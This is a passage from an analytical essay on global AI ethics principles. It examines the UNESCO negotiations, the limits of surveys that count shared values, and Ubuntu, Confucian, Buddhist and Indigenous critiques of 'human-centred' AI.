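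The annex includes every initiative just named except China's Harmonious AI Principles. Since it reproduces paragraphs as they stood when delegates moved them, someone had probably deleted those principles earlier. The report doesn't connect this with the loss of "harmony" from the value, although both happened between September and June. The remaining list is not purely Western, since it includes the African Union's and the Arab League's working groups on AI.

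### The grounds for non-discrimination

In the first version the experts wrote that human dignity does not depend on, among other things, "gender and sexual orientation". In September they expanded this to "sexual orientation and gender identity" and repeated it in the paragraphs on diversity and on fairness. The adopted list omits sexual orientation and gender identity. It covers "race, colour, descent, gender, age, language, religion, political opinion, national origin", ethnic and social origin, economic or social condition of birth, disability "and any other grounds".

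Geingos recorded how delegates arrived at this list but not who objected to what. In April, they disagreed about the grounds and left paragraphs 13 and 19 in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. A working group proposed a list, but the plenary of all delegations did not approve it. In talks between the sessions, delegates accepted the same list for the paragraphs on fairness and on sensitive data, then copied it into the two bracketed paragraphs.

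The new list is shorter, but it adds race, colour and descent, which were not on the September list. It no longer mentions indigenous origin separately. The paragraph on sensitive data also changed. The experts had given "health and sexual life" as an example of information that needs extra security, and the new version keeps health data but drops sexual life.

The phrase "any other grounds" could still cover sexual orientation. A government that wants to protect gay people from a discriminatory algorithm can rely on it, while one that doesn't can argue that delegates saw the words "sexual orientation" and adopted a list without them. The protection now depends on how each government reads the phrase, and the people who need it most are likely to live under governments that read it narrowly. Consensus drafting can remove a protection in this way without any state having to argue against it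 in public.

Negotiators also disagreed about gender. Russia was uncomfortable with the term "gender diversity" in paragraph 92, which is about encouraging girls and women to enter AI research, and proposed "gender equality" or a reference to boys and men. A strong consensus favoured keeping the original term, and Russia asked the rapporteur to note that not every country recognises the concept. However, paragraph 90, which in September referred to violence against people of "all other types of gender identities", now refers to "under-represented groups" instead.

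### Rights before custom

Paragraph 65 sets out how far states may take local customs and religious traditions into account, and its emphasis changed over the year. In May 2020 its main instruction was that AI actors should respect customs and traditions, while remaining consistent with human rights standards. In September the experts made following human rights law the main instruction and respect for custom the accompanying one. Under the final wording, reached by June 2021, states give custom "full consideration", a slightly stronger phrase than before, but human rights take precedence.

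At the last session, Iran and Russia tried to delete the reference to human rights taking precedence. Russia also wanted to delete "local customs and religious traditions". Its two deletions would have removed both the priority of rights and the mention of custom from the paragraph, although a government that resisted the priority of rights might be expected to defend custom. Geingos did not report either country's reasons. The other delegates kept the existing wording, which they considered a "very delicate" balance between social diversity and human rights.

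A dispute over the preamble concerned the same ranking in a more abstract form. Some states feared that people might come to see human rights as unsuited to AI and replace them with ethics. Ruttkamp-Bloem assured them that the group she chaired had never intended this, but the states insisted on a clear hierarchy, with human rights law as the most important source and ethical values as guidance. GPD had pressed for much the same in April, arguing that an "ethical" approach could let states avoid their obligations. The hierarchy also applies to paragraph 23, which can guide how a state carries out its human rights obligations but does not justify departing from them.

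Delegates were more willing to accept differences between countries in law than in rights. The September draft described global ethical standards as "harmonizing" AI law across countries. Some governments objected that nobody had an international mandate to harmonize it and that varied norms might even be useful because they allow for improvement. The adopted text refers instead to "developing" norms.

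### Who put objections on record

Geingos's report covers the disputes in 27 paragraphs. Iran is named in ten of them, Russia in nine, the United Kingdom and Singapore in two each, and Japan, Poland and Morocco in one each. No country in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Latin America appears as a party to a dispute. Countries in these regions may still have spoken, because the report usually names a state when it asked for its dissent to be noted. A delegation that was content or made its point informally would not be named.

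The objections were mostly about law, sovereignty and procedure. Iran, for example, wanted the text to condemn unilateral coercive measures, meaning sanctions, and most other states thought this outside UNESCO's remit. Russia proposed the words "on a voluntary basis", which delegates accepted although several considered them unnecessary. Four other disputes have more to do with culture or with the position of poorer countries:

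- **The right to development.** Iran and others wanted the text to mention this right explicitly, because of its importance for developing countries. Delegates could not agree where to put it. As a compromise they added "development" to two passages of the preamble and cited the UN's 1986 declaration on the right in a third.
- **Indigenous and minority languages.** The experts had asked for teaching materials on AI ethics in "local languages". Delegates added "including indigenous languages" (paragraph 106) but left out "minority languages", which they thought the word "local" already covered. Russia was concerned that this could exclude linguistic minorities.
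- **Legal personality.** A strong consensus supported the rule that AI systems should not have legal personality themselves (paragraph 68). Japan did not want to close the door on the subject. It would be easy to explain this by Japanese attitudes to robots, but Japan's stated reason was that there was no international consensus and that the question might matter later.
- **New rights.** In September the experts had written that people "have the right to be aware" when an algorithm is behind a decision. Some governments preferred to keep to the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the text now says that people "should be fully informed". Privacy remained a right. Britain and Singapore would have preferred the Universal Declaration's own formula, which forbids arbitrary interference with a person's "privacy, family, home or correspondence".

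Poorer countries got only part of what Iran and its allies had asked for on development. The Recommendation treated Indigenous languages more favourably than the experts' draft had. The governments' caution weakened a rights protection for everyone, whatever their culture, and in this case, at least, Geingos recorded the reason.

### The advantage of the existing draft

Al Mulla's rules of procedure affected all of these disputes. In April every delegation agreed to discuss only amendments that were highly important to a country, concerned the substance of the text and preserved its effectiveness. They also agreed to avoid reopening earlier debates and to leave aside "specific language, style, or other details". Delegates often withdrew amendments that nobody else supported. Late proposals failed automatically, including Iran's proposal to cite a UN agenda on the information society and Russia's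 proposal to change the passages on impact assessment.

Without such rules, 102 governments would probably not have finished in time. But the rules favoured the existing draft text. Paragraphs 14 (on harm to communities), 25 (on proportionality) and 65 (on custom) all caused arguments but ended up in their original form.

The March 2021 draft therefore greatly influenced the result, and its preparation is the least visible part of the process. Only 48 states had commented on the experts' text. Geingos described the secretariat's two months of work on it only as "addressing and integrating the comments". The word "harmony" seems to have been removed from the value at this stage. A delegation that had sent no comments in 2020 and wanted the word back in April would first have had to persuade the others that it was a matter of substance, not style.

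## Which values do the principles share, and which do they leave out?

Researchers who survey AI ethics documents collect dozens or hundreds of texts and count how often each value appears. These counts are not enough to establish that the world already agrees on a core of AI principles, or that the West wrote them, though they can seem to show either.

### Two early surveys

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 documents from companies, governments, universities and campaign groups. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence*, is the preprint of the survey that UNESCO's preamble echoes. They found 27 of the documents through four web pages that listed such texts, 28 through Google searches for six English phrases, such as "AI principles", 17 by following up references, and 12 by watching for new releases until 23 April 2019. The OECD adopted its Recommendation a month later, too late for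 inclusion. They accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two then grouped the tags into eleven values.

| Value | Documents, out of 84 | Some of the terms counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, diversity, redress |
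| Avoiding harm | 60 | safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Doing good | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

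No value appeared in all 84 documents, and only five appeared in more than half. Solidarity appeared in the fewest, mostly in connection with jobs.

Twenty of the documents came from the United States, 14 from the United Kingdom, 19 from the EU's institutions and its other member states, and four from Japan. None came from Africa, South America or China. Jobin and colleagues concluded that richer countries had more influence on the debate than poorer ones, and worried that local knowledge and cultural pluralism might suffer. Their conclusion is about who publishes guidelines, and it compares richer countries, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with poorer ones, rather than Western countries with non-Western ones. They did not compare the values in documents from different regions, so their count cannot show that the content of the principles is Western.

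*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) did make that comparison. The team, based mainly in Brazil, thought the earlier samples were too small. They merged two public collections, 167 documents from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch and 90 from the Linking AI Principles project, then removed duplicates and searched the web for more. This gave them 200 documents from 37 countries, in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish.

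The most common values were much the same as before: transparency, reliability and safety, justice, privacy, and accountability. Europe and North America had the same top five. In Asia, human welfare and the avoidance of harm ranked fifth, appearing in 74% of documents, and accountability ranked sixth, at 70%. By this measure the regions hardly differ. But western Europe, the United States and Canada supplied about two thirds of the documents, while Latin America supplied seven and Africa one.

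### Recent comparisons

For *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues collected 13 texts that international bodies had issued since 2018, eight of them from the EU. A legal researcher coded six by hand, including the OECD and UNESCO Recommendations, and identified 75 concepts, only 18 of which occurred in all six texts. Privacy, labour and risk were among the main concepts in the OECD's text, while UNESCO's gave more prominence to environmental protection, gender equality and AI literacy.

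Güzelergene, Cinar and Nayir (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, found transparency, responsibility and trustworthiness in all five of the reports they compared, which two researchers coded independently with close agreement. They concluded that the difficulty now is incompatible ways of applying the principles, not a lack of shared ones. That may be right for the organisations they chose (UNESCO, the OECD and three European bodies), but they left out national frameworks, which they acknowledge may reflect quite different cultural values.

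*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) compares 74 governments' AI strategies and finds that human rights, human dignity, and diversity and inclusion are persistently underrepresented. UNESCO's members put all of these among their four values, so governments that agree to a value at UNESCO do not necessarily give it much space in their own strategies.

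### How counting can overstate agreement

A survey can count two documents as endorsing privacy even when they treat it differently. Corrêa and colleagues give an example from an earlier survey by Fjeld and colleagues, who found privacy in 97% of 36 documents. Two documents that both count as supporting privacy are a Chinese white paper of 2018, which accepted that AI could gather more information about people than they had consented to share, and an Indian discussion paper, which called for a massive effort to raise public awareness so that people could consent effectively.

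The meaning of fairness varies in a similar way. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, connected it with economic opportunities for all, while an industry forum in New Zealand defined it as AI systems not unjustly harming people. One company's code made algorithms accountable, whereas most documents hold only developers accountable. Golpayegani and colleagues call this pattern "same terminology, different values" and also see it in the terms "trustworthy" and "human-centric".

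The categories can also hide differences. Jobin and colleagues counted "diversity" and "plurality" under justice, so calls for respect between cultures and for unbiased training data could add to the same total. Corrêa and colleagues included solidarity in their initial list of values to look for, but not in their final 17. They kept a category only if it appeared more than ten times and did not fit into another, and they don't say which condition ruled out solidarity.

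Agreement is also weaker evidence of shared values when documents copy one another. The G20 took its principles from the OECD's, so finding accountability in both is closer to one observation than two.

These cautions apply to the strongest recent claim of convergence. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) examined the Linking AI Principles collection, which by then held over 100 frameworks, and found "deep ethical convergence despite cultural diversity". The ten shared themes include fairness, privacy, sustainability and human dignity. But Younas identified them by interpreting the project's keywords and did not report how many frameworks contain each theme or where those frameworks came from. Corrêa and colleagues had used an earlier version of the same collection, so the two findings are not independent.

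Younas acknowledges that people may arrive at fairness through equity, Confucian harmony or divine justice, and holds that what matters is "mutual recognition" that the question is worth addressing together. This is weaker agreement than "deep ethical convergence" suggests. Two governments can agree that privacy matters and still disagree about whether the police may read a suspect's messages. Younas also observes that many frameworks refer to or echo others and takes this as a sign of dialogue between cultures, though it could equally mean that later frameworks borrowed from earlier ones.

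### How sampling can overstate Western dominance

Jobin and colleagues searched in English, so they could not include documents that existed only in Chinese, Arabic or Swahili. They acknowledged that a "language bias" might have skewed their sample, which had no documents from China. Corrêa and colleagues later found 11, though some of these may have been published after the first search.

Even so, 11 documents seems low for a country that published more AI papers than the United States in 2019. India, another large centre of AI talent, supplied one. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that they missed texts because they could read only some languages, lacked good databases and did not always know where to look.

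They also looked only for guidelines, but a society can state its values about technology in other forms, such as laws. They report that 17 of the African Union's 55 members had privacy and data protection laws, yet only one document in the survey came from Africa. The sample contains a single text from a religious institution, the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* from the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, though some mosques, temples or churches elsewhere have probably made statements about AI too. Language is also still a problem, since the 2026 comparison of national strategies excluded 11 that were not in English.

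European documents also shape Chinese academic debate, which takes place largely outside the languages the surveys covered, so Western influence is not just an artefact of how the surveys searched. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a study of Chinese academic writing, found 110 publications that referred to ethical guidelines. More than half cited European ones, including the EU's data protection law, while 28 cited guidelines from the Chinese government. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics appeared in 37, compared with 21 for the most popular Chinese government text. Scholars may cite a guideline to criticise it, so these figures are weak evidence of which values they hold.

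### Ten values in the two Recommendations

Reading two texts in full avoids some of these problems. The table covers nine values that critics might expect international principles to neglect, plus individual autonomy for contrast. "Present" means that the drafters ask somebody to act on the value, or develop it beyond a mention. "In passing" means that the value appears only in a list or in support of something else. The numbers refer to paragraphs in the UNESCO text.

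| Value | OECD, 2024 text | UNESCO, 2021 text |
|---|---|---|
| Individual autonomy | Present: "autonomy of individuals", supported by "human agency and oversight" | Present: AI should not undermine "freedom and autonomous decision-making" (24) |
| Solidarity | Absent; the nearest phrase is "social protection" | Present: "bond of solidarity" (23), "responsibility of solidarity" (28) |
| Duties to community | Absent | In passing: "every human belongs to a greater whole" (23) |
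| Harmony | Absent | Absent; the nearest phrase is "a permanent search for peaceful relations" (23) |
| Religious or spiritual life | Absent | In passing: "religion" (19), "religious traditions" (65) |
| Future generations | Absent; the nearest phrase is "sustainable development" | In passing: "present and future generations" (8) |
| Indigenous knowledge | Absent | Present: "indigenous languages and knowledges" (94) |
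| Language | Absent | Present: "respect for multilingualism" (28) |
| The worth of nature | In passing: "protecting natural environments" | Present: "Environment and ecosystem flourishing" (heading above 17) |
| Cultural diversity | In passing: "diversity", of no stated kind | Present: "respect cultural diversity" (8) |

Of the ten values, only individual autonomy is present in both the OECD and UNESCO texts. The OECD text mentions two others in passing and omits seven, while UNESCO's omits only harmony. This comparison makes the OECD text look emptier than it is, because the choice of values favours the critics. If the list had transparency, safety and accountability instead, the two texts would look much alike.

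UNESCO's Recommendation is also several times longer, which gives any value more chances to appear. A fairer comparison uses only its chapter on values and principles (paragraphs 13 to 47). That chapter doesn't mention future generations or Indigenous knowledge, but it does mention solidarity, language, nature, cultural diversity and Indigenous Peoples' governance of their data. Length therefore explains some of the difference, but not most of it.

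Several of the entries are matters of judgement:

- **Solidarity.** The OECD never uses the word, but it asks governments to support workers who lose their jobs to AI. Jobin and colleagues counted "social security" as solidarity, so they might have marked it present.
- **Duties to community.** UNESCO doesn't say what a person owes the greater whole. It comes closest to a relational ethic in its health chapter, where it wants developers to consider "a patient's relationships with their family" (121).
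- **Indigenous knowledge.** UNESCO encourages states to use AI in preserving and promoting this knowledge. That treats it as heritage. Nothing in the passage suggests that it might change anyone's idea of what good AI is.
- **The worth of nature.** The OECD values natural environments as part of a list of outcomes that invigorate growth and well-being. UNESCO calls the environment a necessity for "humanity and other living beings" (17) and ends with concern for ecosystems "both living and non-living" (141). Neither organisation says outright that a river or a forest matters for its own sake.

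### Why a value might be missing

A value may be absent because it lies outside the organisation's mandate, because negotiators wanted a text that everyone could accept, or because the drafters' outlook kept them from thinking of it. Only the last reason would show that the drafters were culturally narrow, and it is the hardest to establish.

The bodies' mandates explain much of the difference between the texts. UNESCO confines its Recommendation to issues within its mandate and names education, science, culture and communication as its central domains, so it was likely to discuss languages and heritage. The OECD set out to foster innovation and trust. Most of its members also belonged to UNESCO and approved the Recommendation two years later, so their governments are unlikely to have found solidarity or cultural diversity unacceptable in themselves. Golpayegani et al. and Güzelergene et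 al. also link differences between the texts to each body's mandate.

But the two organisations differed in their drafters and procedures as well as their mandates, and comparing the finished texts cannot separate the effects of these differences. The OECD's mandate also did not rule out every missing value, since the OECD devoted a whole recommendation to the labour market, the context in which Jobin and colleagues most often found solidarity.

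UNESCO produced the fuller list despite its far larger membership, which suggests that the search for agreement was not the main reason for omissions. This evidence is not decisive, because negotiators can also reach consensus by letting each delegation add a phrase it cares about. Harmony is the only missing value in the table whose absence the drafts help to explain. UNESCO's experts had included it and the mandate had not changed, so neither the experts' outlook nor the mandate can explain its later removal. Most likely, governments or the secretariat wanted wording that more states could accept.

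The evidence mostly does not show why the OECD left particular values out. The Recommendation does not mention religion, for example. An economic organisation has little reason to discuss religion, delegates may have preferred to avoid a divisive subject, or experts from ministries and AI laboratories may not have thought of it. The text would have the same gap in each case. If the OECD published the expert group's final document beside the adopted version, readers could identify any values that were dropped during the committee's work. If neither version mentioned religion, it would still be unclear whether the experts had set it aside as outside their brief or had never considered it.

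## What does "human-centred" mean, and who objects to it?

Governments and companies use "human-centred" in at least three ways, depending on what they contrast humans with. When the contrast is with machines, it means that people keep control. For example, a doctor makes the final decision rather than a diagnostic system, and someone can switch the system off. When the contrast is with the community, it means that a policy protects each person's choices and data, even against the wishes of relatives or neighbours. When the contrast is with the rest of nature, it means that AI counts as good when it benefits people, and a river matters only as far as people need it.

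These ideas don't depend on each other. Somebody who wants doctors to overrule machines can also think that families should decide together about their data and that forests matter for their own sake. But policymakers tend to mix the ideas. In its *Comparison of AI guidelines*, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications sets the OECD's second principle beside a passage from the EU's ethics guidelines. In that passage, the EU's experts ask for "human-centric design principles" and human oversight of work processes, which concern machines, but they also want people to keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves", which concerns the individual.

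### The OECD's wording in 2019 and 2024

The OECD does not define "human-centred" in its Recommendation. The OECD (2023) text kept the 2019 wording of the principles. The table compares that wording with the current text from May 2024.

| Passage | 2019 wording | 2024 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Heading of the second principle | "Human-centred values and fairness" | "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", with fairness and privacy added |
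| What AI actors should respect | "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values" | "the rule of law, human rights, democratic and human-centred values" |
| Autonomy | "freedom, dignity and autonomy" | "freedom, dignity, autonomy of individuals" |
| Example of a safeguard | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
| Approach named in the preamble | "human-centric" | "human-centric" |
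| What the first principle should invigorate | "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being" | "inclusive growth, well-being, sustainable development and environmental sustainability" |

In 2024 the OECD moved "human-centred" from the heading to the clause below, where it had not appeared before. In 2019 a reader could take "human-centred values" as a collective name for rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the new text lists it beside them, and it is unclear what it adds. The OECD explains only that it expanded some headings for clarity, which does not suggest that it had critics of human-centredness in mind. The G20 (2019) had already copied the older heading and the older phrase about autonomy.

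The change to "autonomy of individuals" matters more for cultural pluralism. The 2019 wording did not specify whose autonomy the OECD meant, so somebody from a communal tradition could have applied it to a family or a people. The new wording excludes that reading, though the drafters may have named individuals only to avoid confusion with the "autonomy" of AI systems, which the OECD mentions in its definition.

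### Japan's human-centric AI

The phrase is also used outside the West. The Japanese technology company Fujitsu proposed "collaborative, human centric AI" in 2015, when it launched its Zinrai products. Japan settled its own principles in March 2019, two months before the OECD adopted its text. Osamu Sudoh's Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI had worked on them during the OECD negotiations. *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* bases seven principles on three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability.

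Japan's seven principles emphasise individual rights and choice rather than a more communal idea of the human. Under the first, AI must not infringe rights guaranteed by the constitution and international standards, and people "must judge and decide for themselves how to use it". The council worries that people will depend on AI too much, or that somebody will use it to manipulate their decisions. On privacy, it wants individuals to be substantially involved in managing their own data. Its ideal society is one where people with diverse backgrounds pursue their own well-being while respecting that of others.

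The council cites European and American work on AI when it discusses how to define the technology, and it may have taken some of its moral vocabulary from there too. But Japanese officials and scholars chose these words for Japan's own use, so a critic can't show that an individualist sentence is foreign to a country just by pointing to that country's older traditions.

### Persons through other persons

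The most developed objection to the individualist reading draws on Ubuntu, whose best-known maxim is that a person is a person through other persons. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, separates two claims in Ubuntu. The first, which philosophers call relational personhood, is that someone becomes a person through relations with family and community, not through solitary reasoning. The second is that a person has to actively seek harmony with others, and that leaving them alone and respecting their rights isn't enough. Yilma therefore describes Ubuntu as concerned more with duties than with rights.

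Sabelo Mhlambi applied this to AI in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). According to the Berkman Klein Center, its thesis is that the harms of AI, and of automated decisions in particular, are in essence violations of relational personhood. Wright's *Research summary* (2020) sets out the argument. Western thinkers made rationality, which somebody can have alone, the mark of a person. Under Ubuntu, people maintain their personhood by how they treat their community, and they can lose it and regain it. Mhlambi judges this by three pillars: social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Digital surveillance violates dignity by destroying privacy and treating people as separate bundles of data. Predictive policing also treats people this way when it assesses a man from his data points, apart from his community.

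Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, apply this argument to the principle of autonomy. They argue that AI ethics currently formalises autonomy as rational self-determination, a mainly liberal idea from Western philosophy. By this definition, a system respects people if it leaves their choices to them. They think this misses many of the ways AI can violate autonomy, especially for people who are already marginalised. They want to keep the principle but rebuild it as relational autonomy, drawing on Ubuntu and other moral philosophy.

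Tiribelli argues in *Inequalities and artificial intelligence* (2023) that the liberal version overlooks how oppression can shape people's options and even their judgements about them. A choice may therefore be free and well reasoned and still confirm an injustice. Feminist and communitarian philosophers in the West have also made this criticism, so the dispute is not simply between African and European thought.

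The charge is hard to prove against the OECD, which mentions the autonomy of individuals without describing it. It applies better to UNESCO, which describes autonomy as control in its phrase about keeping individuals in control of their data.

Philosophers who use Ubuntu do not all reject human-centredness, and they disagree about machines. *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots* (2022) argues that robots could displace the relations through which we become fully human, since nobody can experience solidarity or reciprocity with a robot. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, raises a similar question about chatbots that simulate human social life without sharing in it. Both put humans ahead of machines. But Jecker, Atiure and Ajei (2022), in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, use Ubuntu to argue that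 a social robot could have moral standing because of its relations with people.

### What would change: consent to a loan app

Suppose a woman applies for a small loan on her phone and agrees to let the app read her contacts and payment history. If the lender has explained what it will do and lets her challenge a refusal, it has done most of what an individualist reading of the principles requires.

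The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) lists three reasons why relational thinkers would not be satisfied. All three apply here:

- Data about one person affects others. Her contacts never agreed to anything, and the lender may think worse of her because of them, or worse of them because of her.
- Knowledge from data is a collective product. The lender's model learns from thousands of borrowers and then scores a neighbour who has never used the app.
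- Data use often reinforces inequality. She may need the money for school fees this week, and the lender wrote the terms.

*Beyond a buzzword* describes privacy as "relational integrity" rather than control over one's own information. For the loan app, this seems to mean that the woman's own refusal would still count, but she could not agree on behalf of her contacts. The lender would also have to examine how its model affects people who never signed up, and borrowers could negotiate the terms as a group.

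Health researchers have moved slightly in this direction. *The Ubuntu Way*, a paper on AI in health research, argues that Ubuntu requires researchers to promote the community's interest as well as the participant's welfare. On this view, researchers owe participants respect because they are part of a community, not because they are separate rational beings. *Beyond the Algorithm* applies the idea to clinical care, describing a system that correctly identifies a patient's risk and recommends the best-supported treatment but ignores the patient's family obligations, religion and ability to keep to the treatment. On a relational view, this technically optimal recommendation may still be a poor one.

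### Confucian and Buddhist versions

Confucian philosophers also think that people become persons through relationships, but they say more about which ones. A person learns to be good as somebody's child, parent, friend or colleague, and each role has its own duties. Pak-Hang Wong builds an ethics of technology on this tradition in *Dao, Harmony and Personhood* (2012). He considers how a technology affects people's relationships as well as whether it respects their choices. Confucian harmony does not require agreement. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that the exemplary person seeks harmony without sameness, while the petty person does the opposite. A government that silences critics in the name of harmony therefore has a weak case, even by Confucian standards.

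The Buddhist objection goes further, because Buddhists deny that there is a permanent self for a policy to put at the centre. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom nonetheless defends privacy in *Analysis and Justification of Privacy from a Buddhist Perspective* (2007). He holds that people still exist as individuals in the everyday sense, and that privacy is worth protecting for its practical benefits, for example in a democracy. He traces violations of privacy to greed, hatred and delusion. So a Buddhist can accept the OECD's rule on privacy while rejecting the idea of the individual that usually comes with it, whereas Mhlambi and Tiribelli want the principle itself to change.

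### Protection from one's own community

Defenders of individual rights reply that people sometimes need protection from the relationships that relational ethicists value. *Violence and Nonviolence* (2024) says relational autonomy can harm as well as help, even though one of the concept's central aims is to protect people from violence and abusive relationships.

Mhlambi's version of Ubuntu is vulnerable to this reply. If people who harm the community can lose their personhood, somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and the neighbours might decide that a gay man or a woman who leaves her husband has caused it. Dignity is one of Mhlambi's pillars, so neighbours who humiliated either of them would be violating Ubuntu, but that may not help the victim much if the neighbours also judge what counts as a violation.

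*A Relational Theory of Dignity and Human Rights* (Metz, 2024) avoids the problem by basing human dignity on the capacity to both give and receive harmonious treatment. For Metz, this means sharing a way of life with others, which includes helping them achieve their aims, and caring about the quality of their lives. People keep this capacity when they are asleep, drunk or enraged, and it does not depend on belonging to a group, so no community can take their dignity away. A human rights violation is then a serious degradation of the capacity, often through extreme unfriendliness. Metz's examples include torture, kidnapping, punishing political speech to prevent a vote, and a rich state's failure to provide food or healthcare when it easily could.

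The theory shows that the reason for a right is separate from who holds it, so an individual can hold a right against her relatives even if the reason for it is relational. The reply therefore succeeds against any ethic that lets the group overrule its members, but not against relational ethics in general. In the loan example, the borrower keeps her veto, and other people gain a say over what affects them.

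Cases where an individual consents but the group objects are harder. Suppose a man wants to give his DNA to a research project, but his clan objects because the sample also contains information about them. Under Metz's account, the clan should support his aims and he should care about their well-being, and it is not obvious which should take priority. Individualist principles settle the case quickly because they leave out the clan's interest.

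### Yilma's three objections to Ubuntu

Yilma accepts that people widely regard AI ethics as too Western but doubts that Ubuntu can correct it.

Yilma first objects that Ubuntu's norms are unclear. Scholars list solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, but these are general terms, and Yilma sees little evidence that solidarity or consensus is distinctively African. In a 2021 resolution, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights named Ubuntu and a "communitarian ethos" as separate values, although Ubuntu is itself communitarian, and added freedom from discrimination, which is already in the Universal Declaration. Even *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare*, which takes an Ubuntu-inspired approach, acknowledges that the concept is difficult and, according to some, impossible to define.

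This objection is weaker than it seems, because "fairness" and "human-centred" are also vague and the OECD adopted both. But decades of legislation and court rulings have narrowed the meaning of fairness, whereas South Africa mentioned Ubuntu in its interim constitution of 1993 and left it out of the final one. Metz's definition of harmony is as precise as most definitions of autonomy, but he presents it as his own philosophical reconstruction of African ideas, so others who invoke Ubuntu need not accept it.

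Yilma's second complaint is that nobody has specified how Ubuntu applies to AI. A developer who reads the maxim that a person is a person through others still doesn't know what to build. Engineers can design for a value only if its content is clear, and Ubuntu has been treated as a worldview, a doctrine and even a guide to business. This seems to be his strongest point. The University of Cape Town piece is more sympathetic to Ubuntu, but it also finds that much of the literature affirms shared values without working out what they imply. Consent and privacy are an exception, though even there the maxim doesn't settle the matter. Mhlambi uses it to defend privacy against surveillance, while others think Ubuntu favours openness among members of a group over individual privacy. Tiribelli's advice to designers is also broad. They should do more than equalise a system's results between groups,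 and use AI to find out which power relations produced the bias.

Finally, Yilma denies that Ubuntu represents Africa. Its own supporters place it mainly in the south of the continent, and Metz's definition of African ethics leaves out about a dozen North African countries. According to research Yilma cites, Ubuntu played no significant part in South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation process after apartheid, and attacks on African migrants suggest that its ideals are not mainstream even there. Yilma also examined five national AI strategies and found only an indirect trace of Ubuntu, in one of them.

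Yilma's objection is persuasive as a description of Africa, but it applies to only some uses of Ubuntu. Kant does not represent Europe, and Europeans often violate dignity, yet nobody concludes that dignity has no place in a common text. Metz says his theory is not just "for Africans". The objection does count against anyone who offers Ubuntu as the African contribution and then considers Africa represented. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* warns against the same habit for a different reason. People who look only to Ubuntu miss African thinkers who have written about movement, encounters with strangers and uncertain futures.

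### Land, animals and machines as kin

Metz ranks human beings above everything else on Earth. In his view, animals can receive friendliness but not fully return it, so they have moral status without dignity, and plants and rocks have neither. Many Indigenous thinkers reject that ranking, so their objection to "human-centred" is quite different from the one based on Ubuntu.

The best-known Indigenous statement on AI, *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper*, edited by Lewis (2020), came out of two workshops and 20 months of discussion among Indigenous people from Aotearoa (New Zealand), Australia, North America and the Pacific. According to its introduction, many Indigenous systems of knowledge "refuse to centre or elevate the human". The engineering body IEEE had made human well-being the goal of AI design, and the group complained that neither IEEE nor the drafters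 of the Montreal and Toronto declarations had questioned the priority of humans. By "protocol" the group means guidelines for starting and keeping up relationships, including those with animals, rocks and wind. On this view, developers are making a relationship that they have to look after, even if they think they are making a product.

Some contributors tried to work this out in practice. Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist, based a method for building computer hardware on the steps for building a sweat lodge, starting from how Lakota people form relationships with stones. An all-Indigenous team made a prototype app that recognises objects and gives the Hawaiian words for them.

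The position paper grew partly out of *Making Kin with the Machines*, an essay by Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) in which kinship with land is literal. In the Hawaiian story of Hāloa, the taro plant grew from the body of a stillborn child, and the child's younger brother tended it, so Hawaiians who care for taro are caring for a relative. The essay's Hawaiian section concludes that nobody can judge how well people live without also looking at the condition of the land, so on this view a policy that measured only human well-being would measure the wrong thing.

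Indigenous people themselves disagree about whether AI belongs among the kin. The essay's Cree author raised the idea at a dinner party of mostly Native friends, and most of them opposed it, some vehemently. One wrote afterwards that AI had already advanced as "exploitative, capitalist technology". Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, said he would accept an AI as kin "but with a proviso", and pointed to the difference between how he would treat a baby giraffe and his own grandchild. Both the essay and the position paper deny that there is a single Indigenous view.

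Later work puts more weight on institutions. Carlson and Worrell (2026), in *No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility*, asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people how they encounter AI in everyday life, and treat AI as part of a wider system that shapes relationships between people and institutions rather than as a standalone tool. Tiribelli (2026), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, compares Ubuntu with Mapuche and Māori ethics and finds their core relational values largely missing from mainstream AI ethics. She proposes "Two-Eyed Seeing", an Indigenous approach that brings together Indigenous and Western knowledge.

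UNESCO's defenders can point out that its Recommendation makes the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems one of four values. This answers the charge of neglect, because a government that approves a data centre without considering its effect on a river is ignoring one of those values. The Indigenous group published its paper in January 2020, before UNESCO's experts had begun to write the Recommendation, so its complaint was not about that text.

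But the Indigenous objection is also about standing. UNESCO asks people to protect ecosystems, but still treats people as the only ones who can have duties or be owed them. If a river is a relative, the community has duties to it that a favourable impact assessment does not fulfil. A common text could perhaps recognise this by giving Indigenous peoples a say over projects on their land, without asking every government to believe that rivers are kin. A person would still have to speak for the river, and communities may disagree about who that should be.

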